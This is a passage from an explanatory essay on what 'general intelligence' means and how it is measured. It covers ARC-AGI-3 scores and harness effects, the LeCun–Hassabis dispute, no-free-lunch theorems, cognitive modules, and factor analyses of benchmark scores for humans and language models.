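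"Humans solve 100%" means that every task was solved by at least one person, and a typical member of the public would score below 100%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 test and solved every task between them. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each task. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but some people failed games that count as solvable by humans. The baseline for each level is the median among only those who completed it.

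On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median human and republished 15 games, so *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns against comparing scores from before and after that date. The table below gives the rescored launch result. The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from the technology site Noqta, and Opus 5's comes from Strands Agents, which makes agent software. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

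| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. It had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

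### What the gap between harnesses means

Astra's two September scores come from the same model playing the same games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories to fit in its working space. TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that even with the reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

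The gap is therefore mostly due to memory. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move and had to rely on notes would probably do worse too, and ARC Prize's human testers did not have to play that way. OpenAI had made a similar case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

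The adapter result is the better guide to what Astra can do in use, but the Standard result is fairer for comparing companies' models. TNW compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and later corrected this, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

A harness can also contain the solution. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by looking up and replaying human moves. In an early experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The researchers had not seen the other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but such a score is weak evidence of learning unless the games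 were new to the harness's designers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores also depend on heavy prompt optimization. That objection is less convincing when applied to the adapter, since keeping earlier reasoning and shortening a history are useful for almost any long task.

ARC Prize does not treat even a full score as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games in its test cover a small part of that range. They leave out the changing rules, unclear goals and chance events found in many real problems. Passing the test removes one reason for denying that a system is an AGI, but other reasons may remain.

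The definition gives another reason for caution, because counting actions measures experience during a game but not what the model knew before it started. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use a test of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Large models certainly have priors beyond Core Knowledge, and nobody knows how much of that extra knowledge helps with the games.

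The score leaves out cost, which is another form of efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### Learning speed as the target

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, want to drop the word "general" and make learning itself the goal. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once. They would measure a system by how quickly it learns new skills.

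The proposal is close to Chollet's, as its authors acknowledge, but they disagree with him about calling such a system general and about using human intelligence as the benchmark. They argue that a self-improving system may surpass human performance without imitating people, so tests centred on people could lead researchers to pursue the wrong goals.

They argue for measuring learning speed because we can time how long a system takes to learn, whereas we could never finish testing an endless list of skills. But somebody must choose what the system learns, and that choice can change which system is faster. Suppose learner C needs 10 examples for a language task and 10,000 for a physical one, while learner D needs 500 for either. If both tasks have equal weight, C needs 5,005 examples on average, so D is much faster. If 99% of the weight is on language, C needs about 110 and is much faster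 than D. Measuring learning speed therefore requires a reference class of tasks, just as measuring breadth does. It also requires a pass mark, since learning to play legal chess takes much less time than learning to beat a grandmaster.

Goldfeder and colleagues include all human tasks in their class, but include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility". They say they have not defined utility precisely, mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. The choice does not affect their argument that adaptability matters, but it does affect the metric, because the same two learners could rank differently under two definitions of utility. Chollet's formula requires the same kind of judgement but makes it explicit through the weight $\omega_T$.

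### When to start counting

A measure of learning speed also needs a starting point. Astra learns faster than the median successful player if counting starts when a game begins, but the comparison looks very different if it starts with the model's first training data. Bach's complaint that an intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. This gap was clear before LLMs. Chollet cites evidence that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive from labelled examples alone, whereas people learn with dozens of hours of practice.

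One reply is that evolution trained people in advance. Chollet thinks evolution can have supplied only a little of the necessary knowledge. Genes pass on information slowly, and only about things that affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time, so nobody inherits knowledge of something as recent as traffic lights. If he is right, the human advantage in sample efficiency is real.

A model's later learning can be impressive even if its training set was huge. In Chollet's formula, $P$ includes only knowledge that helps with the task in question, so having read a million recipes adds almost nothing to a model's $P$ when it plays an unfamiliar game. Astra's result is good evidence that a heavily trained model can learn efficiently afterwards, but it is not evidence that developers could train such a model where data is scarce, for example on a rare disease or a newly invented machine.

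The April 2026 text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models work well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and can check answers exactly, while human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. The claim about people seems too strong, since a good lawyer may reason poorly about engines. Astra's later success at games designed to be unfamiliar also weakens the claim about machines, although these games do provide exact feedback, since it is always clear whether a level has ended.

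### Learning that lasts

Most of the learning described so far disappears when the session ends. A model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game adds notes and reasoning to its context, the material it can read while working, but its weights stay the same. ARC Prize's human testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and could carry lessons from one game to the next, while in the Standard harness the model's notes last only for the current game. Chollet's formula makes a similar simplification by treating the system as blank at the start of each new task, although he thought the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime.

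Continual learning means gaining skills over a long period and keeping them. This is hard to do by changing a neural network's weights, because training on new material can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Test-time training does change the weights, but to suit the task at hand rather than to build up lasting skills.

Several agent builders in 2026 worked around the problem by storing lessons outside the model. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent that revises its memory while playing ARC-AGI-3 games, at regular intervals and whenever it loses or completes a level. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a repeatedly confirmed rule), so that the agent does not mistake early guesses for facts.

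Lessons stored by one model can even help another. Agno, a company that sells agent software, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37% on its own but 96% with notes written by GPT-5.6, while producing a third as much text per game. This is the company's own test. Notes about a game can also contain its solution, so Gemini may have received answers without getting better at finding them.

For many jobs, good notes may be enough. An assistant that has written down a client's preferences doesn't need to store them in its weights. But the model has to find and reread the relevant notes each time, and some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to write down. After a year of keeping notes, an agent could know far more about its work and still be no quicker to learn the next unfamiliar task.

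## Whether human intelligence is general

ARC Prize's definition of AGI, like most others, takes people as the standard, which assumes that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of LLMs, disagrees. In *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he argued that "general intelligence" is just a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People think of themselves as general, he said, but "it's simply an illusion" (quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

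### LeCun's argument

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, published a fuller version in 2026. Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People do well mainly at tasks that mattered for their ancestors' survival.
2. No learner with finite resources can do well at everything.
3. People cannot perceive the tasks that they are unable to do.
4. Human generality is therefore an illusion.

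The 2026 paper supports the first premise by arguing that the abilities people find most natural, such as walking, are the ones most critical to survival rather than the simplest. This is one explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that such abilities are often harder for computers than chess. The third premise explains why almost everybody believes the opposite of the conclusion. LeCun expressed this premise at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 by saying that "we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

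The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is good at chess only by human standards. Programs play far better, and writing one is no longer particularly difficult. LeCun explained on the podcast that playing well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and people have neither the speed nor the memory for it.

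The example shows that people play chess badly compared with machines. It doesn't show that human ability is narrow, because breadth depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark for every task were the best machine's performance, people would fail at chess, arithmetic and much else, but each of those machines would also fail at nearly everything outside its own speciality.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that calling human intelligence general is circular, because people will naturally look general if all the tasks are human activities. Answering this objection requires tasks chosen for reasons other than human skill at them.

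### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) provides the mathematical support for the second premise. It proves that any two methods that look for the best of many options by trying them one at a time perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, walking uphill helps to find the highest point in a landscape with slopes to follow. But most possible landscapes are complete jumbles without such slopes, and on average over all of them, walking uphill works no better than walking downhill or picking points at random.

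A parallel result holds for learning from examples, and a very small case shows why. Suppose a function gives 0 or 1 on each of two inputs. A learner sees the first value and must predict the second. Only four functions are possible:

| First value, second value | Equal weights | Structured weights | "Predict the same" | "Predict the opposite" | "Always predict 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | right | wrong | wrong |
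| 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | wrong | right | right |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | right | wrong | right |

If all four functions are equally likely, every rule scores 50%, because whichever value the learner sees, two functions still fit, and they differ on the other value. The first value therefore contains no information about the second.

The structured weights raise the probability of each of the two constant functions to 0.4. This could describe a world where tomorrow's weather is usually like today's. "Predict the same" now scores 0.4 + 0.4, or 80%, "predict the opposite" scores 20%, and "always predict 1" still scores 50%.

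Wolpert and Macready give a geometric account of the same idea. The structured weights form one list, (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), and the successes of "predict the same" form another, (1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the rule's score, 0.8. Every rule is right about exactly two of the four functions, so with equal weights every score is 0.5. A rule beats the others only if its successes line up with the largest weights.

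The theorems prove that no learner is best regardless of what the world is like. A learner that beats chance must contain some assumption that fits its problems. Data scientists often choose between learning methods by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert later concluded that, without some assumption about the problems, keeping the worst would work equally well, as Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos* summarises. Data scientists still keep the best, because they don't face all possible problems with equal probability.

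Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people meet in practice never have equal weights, but they warn that the existence of structure alone does not justify any particular method. In a world with the opposite structure, where the two changing functions have probability 0.4 each, "predict the same" scores only 20%, so its average over the two structured worlds is 50% again. Something has to fit the learner to the world it is in, and for people evolution did at least part of that fitting.

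None of this implies that a successful learner must be narrow, because how broad it can be depends on how much structure different tasks share. A learner would need separate assumptions for chess, cookery and astronomy if they had nothing in common, but one set of assumptions helps with many tasks if objects usually persist and simple rules often explain a great deal. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training one network on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks share structure and harm it when they compete for the network's capacity. How much structure the world's tasks share is an empirical question that the theorems can't settle.

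The 2026 paper also argues that a learner with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, and presents this as if it were the same theorem. But Wolpert and Macready count only how many options a method has tried and ignore computing time, so their result would apply even to a machine with unlimited computing power. The energy argument therefore needs its own defence. It assumes that each task uses up its own share of the energy, but a person who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for every new subject.

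### Universal intelligence and Turing machines

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote on X in response to the podcast that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. According to The Decoder, Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from. But he wrote that a general system is, in principle, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", and that the brain is approximately such a system. Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

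Hassabis based this on the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. A suitable Turing machine can run any program that any other computer can. A person with enough paper and patience could also carry out any program by hand, so the comparison with the brain is reasonable.

With enough memory, the chip in a washing machine could also run any program. This is a very weak kind of generality because somebody else may have to write the program. Hassabis made the much stronger claim that the brain can *learn* anything computable, and the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't establish that.

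Goldfeder and colleagues object mainly to the words "given enough time and memory". They think it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but they argue that the answer wouldn't matter because real people have limited time, memory and attention. These limits are severe. An ordinary processor can finish a billion steps in about a second, while a person working by hand at one step per second would need about 32 years. A grandmaster who knew a chess program's code perfectly still couldn't run it in his head during a game.

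This rejoinder defeats the argument from Turing machines, at least as a description of what actual people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say that people can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions. This is true, but it is equally true of every machine. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible functions, a number with 309 digits. With 100 inputs, storing the table for one typical function would take about $10^{30}$ bits, far more than all the world's computers can hold.

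Besides, hardly any of these functions contain a pattern to learn. Listing all the answers for a function on ten inputs takes 1,024 bits, and fewer than one in 16 million such functions have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. For the rest, a learner that has seen half the answers has almost no basis for predicting the other half, so failing to learn these functions is not a defect in human intelligence.

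LeCun's argument would be more useful if it concerned only problems that have a learnable pattern and are worth solving. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest some such problems, including statistical inference with very many variables, optimisation under many constraints and the modelling of complex mechanisms. Human judgement is poor at all of these. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

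### Mathematics, spaceflight and chess programs

Mathematics is difficult to reconcile with the first premise. Our ancestors did not survive by proving theorems, yet Wolpert and Macready proved theorems about all possible optimisation problems. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that mathematicians use abstract thought and spatial reasoning, which evolved for other purposes, and that people are slow at mathematics compared with computers. Both points are true of much mathematics, but by making the first, they would concede that abilities that evolved for one range of tasks can also work far outside it.

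According to the paper, people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If this range includes only tasks like those of hunter-gatherers, then algebra is a counterexample. If it includes anything that people can achieve with the brains they evolved, no counterexample is possible, and the premise gives no information about how broad human ability is.

Spaceflight is an especially good test of whether human intelligence is general, because everyday intuitions fail there. A pilot who wants to catch another craft ahead in the same orbit might fire the engine to go faster. This lifts the craft into a higher orbit, which takes longer to go round, so it falls further behind. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for this. Engineers worked out the correct manoeuvres with mathematics, and astronauts learned to fly them.

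No one has flown into orbit without tools, computers and other people's knowledge, so a sceptic can say that spaceflight shows the breadth of a civilisation rather than of a human mind. The same objection can be raised against Hassabis's second reply to LeCun, which does not depend on Turing machines. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

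People also built the chess programs that beat them. The programmers deserve credit for recognising a task at which people are weak, working out why, and making a tool to do it. This ability is different from the program's skill at chess, which they don't acquire by building it, just as someone who builds a crane doesn't become able to lift ten tonnes. Building the programs was harder than the remark about Carlsen suggests. LeCun himself recalled on the podcast that in the 1960s Minsky expected a computer to become the world's best chess player within ten years, and that it took longer.

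AI harnesses raise the same question of whether tools should count. Researchers who test a model with notes, search tools and a calculator should let the people they compare it with use paper and a computer, or else test both without aids. LeCun's chess example and the 747 don't conflict, because the first is about people's unaided memory and the second shows what people can do with every aid available.

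Chess also counts against the third premise. LeCun gave route planning, chess and solving equations as examples of tasks at which humans are terrible, but people understand all three very well and can measure exactly how badly they do. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention as an animal ability people lack, isn't hidden from us either, since biologists study it in bats and engineers build sonar.

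The most important blind spots may be ones nobody has thought of, and no list of known weaknesses could rule that out. But if people can't conceive of these problems, LeCun can't give an example of one. The number of possible functions is no substitute for an example, because nearly all of them are tables with no pattern. The premise is best taken as a reason for caution about claims that people can understand everything, but it does not show that the abilities people do have are few or closely related.

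### Modules and general learning

Evolutionary psychologists disagree about whether the mind contains any general ability. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) describe a view, associated with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that the mind is a collection of modules. Each module evolved to solve one problem that recurred over many generations and affected survival. For example, a bird that hides food may have an excellent memory for places without being clever in other ways. Researchers have proposed human modules for detecting cheats, recognising faces and distinguishing animals from lifeless things, and some hold that the entire mind consists of modules.

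The case for modules resembles the no-free-lunch argument. A mind without built-in assumptions would not know which of countless sights and sounds to attend to. It would have too many possible responses to choose from, and might meet some dangers too seldom to learn about them. Even if it found the right response, it might find it too late. A module avoids these difficulties by responding quickly and automatically to one kind of situation.

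Burkart and colleagues accept that every mind needs some guidance of this sort, but argue that it need not take the form of modules. Evolution can instead supply biases that steer a general learning ability without fixing the complete behaviour. For example, human infants prefer to look at faces, and some animals learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. Burkart and colleagues add that biologists have rarely managed to match a specialised behaviour to its own separate unit of the nervous system, even in invertebrates.

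People can appear to have modules for activities that are far too recent to have evolved, such as solving algebraic equations or recognising good chess moves, because enough practice lets them do these things quickly and with little effort. Burkart and colleagues call such skills secondary modules, in contrast to primary modules, which evolution provides. A primary module should be much the same in every member of a species, as when kittens pounce on small moving objects, while secondary modules vary with experience. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, but genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not.

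Carlsen's skill is clearly of the second kind. He learned to see good moves, even if he now sees them instantly, and a child with the same genes in a society without chess would have learned something else. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from evolved modules to the first premise, because a mind could have many modules and still acquire skills that no module evolved to provide.

Burkart and colleagues also cite the general factor, *g*, which typically explains around 40% of the variation in people's test performance, but this is weaker evidence for a general ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that *g* is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of the mind. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence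 of domain-general intelligence*. *g* also describes differences between people, whereas LeCun's argument is about what people in general can do. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no *g* to measure, however broad those abilities were.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the minds of humans and other vertebrates are mixtures of primary and secondary modules, in proportions that vary between species. They cite work by Cosmides herself to support the view that specialised mechanisms and general intelligence can coexist. Some defenders of modules now use "module" so broadly that it includes specialised learning systems and central control, and a mind made of such modules could easily have general intelligence.

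Culture helps explain how a general learning ability could have evolved. Learning is slow and needs a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and a young animal learning alone may pick up habits that are useless or dangerous. Copying its mother and other adults is safer, because they have at least survived. Copying also requires practice. A young ape that watches an adult extract food still has to try it many times, so natural selection for learning from others tends to favour individual learning as well. Burkart and colleagues call this the cultural intelligence approach, and think it fits the evidence best.

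People also get most of their skills from culture. A schoolchild learns in a few years algebra that mathematicians took many centuries to develop, and would almost certainly not have invented it alone. The range of human skills therefore depends on other people as well as on the individual brain. LeCun is right that a person without teachers or tools is very limited, but a brain that could handle only the tasks of its evolutionary past could not learn algebra even from a teacher.

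### Generalists

Human intelligence is general in the modest sense that, with teaching, tools and practice, people can learn to perform usefully at a very wide range of tasks, including many that did not exist while the human brain was evolving. It is clearly not general in the universal sense, and Hassabis never said it was. It is also better at some tasks than others.

Goldfeder and colleagues would object to calling this "general". They consider Chollet's statement that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense a contradiction in terms. Yet they cite ecologists who describe a generalist organism as one with traits suited to various environments but without the ideal combination for any of them. People fit that description well, and the word is useful in ecology even though no organism thrives everywhere. A generalist is expected to lose to a specialist at the specialist's task,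 as Carlsen does to chess computers.

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is therefore about what "general" means. Both accept that finite systems must specialise to some extent and that Carlsen does not play perfect chess. LeCun compares people with everything that might be possible, while Hassabis compares their achievements with what their brains evolved to do. The 2026 paper's warning against aiming only to imitate people holds whichever meaning is right, since even generalists do some valuable tasks badly.

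The remaining sense also leaves open whether a machine should match one person or all of them. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that Chen, lead author of a 2026 *Nature* article on whether AI already has human-level intelligence, says no individual human knows everything or can solve every problem. ARC Prize's definition, however, refers to any skill a human can acquire. A surgeon might have become a concert pianist instead, but nobody lives long enough to master every profession.

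## Whether general ability is more than a collection of special ones

A person or machine that can do many things might rely on one general ability or on many separate ones. Psychologists have studied this question for more than a century by comparing people's scores on different tests. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to LLMs.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to have a good memory and to be good at puzzles about shapes. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*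 (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average in people. Biologists have found a similar pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer.

Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, lies behind these correlations. One common way to look for such a factor is to find the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. If $k$ tests have the same spread of scores and every pair correlates at $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

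$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With three tests that all correlate at 0.8, the share is 2.6/3, or 87%. At 0.4, it is 1.8/3, or 60%.

The share also depends on the number of tests. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.4 give 45%, while three uncorrelated tests give 33%, so a high percentage from a handful of tests is less impressive than it looks. A related method, factor analysis, leaves out the part of each score that has nothing in common with the other tests. Its percentages are often shares of only the common variation, so they can't be compared directly with shares of the total.

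### A pattern or a cause

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, emphasises the distinction between the general factor, *g*, as a statistical pattern and as a cause. The pattern is just a number that summarises much of the variation in people's scores, while the cause is something in the mind that makes the scores rise together. Spearman thought of this cause as a kind of "mental energy", and the later psychologist Arthur Jensen thought of it as fast or efficient processing in the brain.

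Defenders of *g* point out that *g* scores from very different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so they rank people in almost the same order. The scores also predict health and success at school and work. But all this could be true even if *g* were only a good summary of a person's abilities and not their cause. A decathlete's total points, for example, help predict how well she will do at an unfamiliar sport, but they don't cause her to do well.

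In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the kind of correlations Spearman found between test scores can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes, and each person is good at some and bad at others by chance. If every test draws on 50 of these processes at random, any two tests share about 25, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to the correlation found in real people.

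Later psychologists offered other explanations. According to mutualism, abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words and can then read harder books. According to process overlap theory, many tests draw on some of the same processes, such as those that control attention. In both theories, no single ability causes the positive correlations between test scores. All these accounts predict the correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which is right.

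### Do language models' scores rise together?

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, an online repository, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

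Part of the difference may come from the tests. Machines don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck and raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The tests were also more alike than those in a good set of tests for people. Nine of the 12 came from the same question bank, and none tested spatial ability.

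Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors under the general one, as in a standard theory of human ability, but found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and specialist knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training. Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement, but they did not go that far. Chollet raises much the same question when he asks whether a high score shows an ability to learn or just extensive preparation.

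Krakauer used fewer models but followed them over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

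Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, leaving out the science benchmark.

| Period | Models | First component's share on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, models improved in step while every company followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, then diverged as companies began to specialise. The last period includes reasoning models such as o1, which seem to do especially well at hard mathematics and science. But four models are far too few to establish a trend. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual test for a second factor, which compares real scores with randomly shuffled ones, can't be applied to the last period. In every sample large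 enough for this test, only the first factor passed.

The fall between the two middle periods is better supported, because it also appears when the science benchmark is included (from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period). Krakauer attributes it to real differences in how companies built their models. Another possible explanation is that later models scored close to the maximum on some older benchmarks. When scores bunch together, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, and correlations can fall without any change in how the models' abilities are organised.

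Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. This is weak evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, such as knowledge at the expense of programming, because removing the component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in it, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average about −0.25, even if there is no trade-off between abilities. Krakauer's average was −0.24. It is more informative that hard mathematics still correlated positively with science, and school arithmetic with programming.

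A newer and larger sample gives little sign that the general factor has disappeared. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that require tools. Among the 96 entries with scores on all 12, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. Some entries are the same model with different reasoning settings, but keeping only one entry per model made the first factor more dominant, so the duplicates did not create it.

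*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But the reason may simply be that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

### Progress, size and shared data

Steady progress can make scores on different tests correlate without a general ability. A company might have one team that improves mathematics and another that improves translation. If each team adds ten points a year and they never share work, the two scores will correlate perfectly across the company's models over five years. The first component will account for all the variation, even though the two abilities have nothing to do with each other.

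To remove this effect, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed only how far the score was above or below the prediction. The first component's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu made a similar correction, and the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this second change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

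The correction may also remove too much. If models have a general ability that has improved over time, removing the part of their scores that dates predict will also remove some of that improvement. A general factor that remains after the correction can't be due to a shared upward trend alone, but if the factor shrinks, that doesn't show that the part removed wasn't general ability.

Model size raises a similar difficulty. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 sets of tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it looked more like a stand-in for size than a capability. Correcting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

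Kearns then built a statistical model that corrected for size and stretched the differences between scores near 0% or 100%. The dominant factor split into two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). Stretching the scores without correcting for size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to have caused the split. In Zhu's data, however, a similar change of scale made the first factor stronger. The number of factors therefore depends partly on technical choices that have little to do with intelligence.

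Even a perfect correlation with model size would be hard to interpret. Ilić and Gignac compare a model's parameters with the density of neurons in a brain, which suggests that size might be one source of general ability. But a large network may just have room for more separate skills, as a large library has room for more books on every subject.

Shared training data could also explain why scores in different subjects rise together. Nearly all LLMs learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If one developer gathers more and better text than another, its model will probably get better material on history, law and programming, and its scores in all three will rise even if it learns each subject separately. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at and work on them together, a problem psychologists don't have with human test-takers.

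The data may support both a general factor and special ones. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They judged that the best one had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They warn that many of these models are modified copies of a few originals, so the results partly reflect which model families people like to copy. They also found that improvement with size on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another.

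Changing a model would give better evidence than comparing finished ones. If training a model further on mathematics alone also improved its legal reasoning, planning and reading, the abilities would have to share something. If only its mathematics improved, that would support the view that general ability is a collection of special ones. Developers can run this experiment on machines, but nobody can rerun a person's schooling from the same starting point.

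### What a general factor leaves out

A strong general factor does not mean a system is broadly competent. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on mathematics but 0%, 5% and 10% on common sense. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one component accounts for all the variation, yet all three models have almost no common sense. If they all scored zero on common sense, those scores would not vary, so researchers could not use them to learn how the two abilities are related.

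The general factor describes a group, so nobody can test a single model for it. This is a problem for Gignac and Eva Szodorai's proposal to use "AGI" for the presence of positive correlations across AI systems instead of for a level of performance. The proposal follows how psychologists speak of general intelligence, which people have at every level of ability. But a group of very weak models could then show AGI, since correlations can't establish how broad or how good the models' abilities are.

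The factor is more useful for predicting how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken. Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others accounted for about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to about 81%, so the abilities had some structure that a single average didn't capture. The advantage was small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

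Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, likewise found that a single capability score predicts most benchmark results well but can't fully describe a model. They cite an analysis that found a second component, jokingly named "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models at the time. The overall score may be enough for choosing a model for general office work, but someone who needs a model to read diagrams should check its performance on that task separately.

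### The case for specialists

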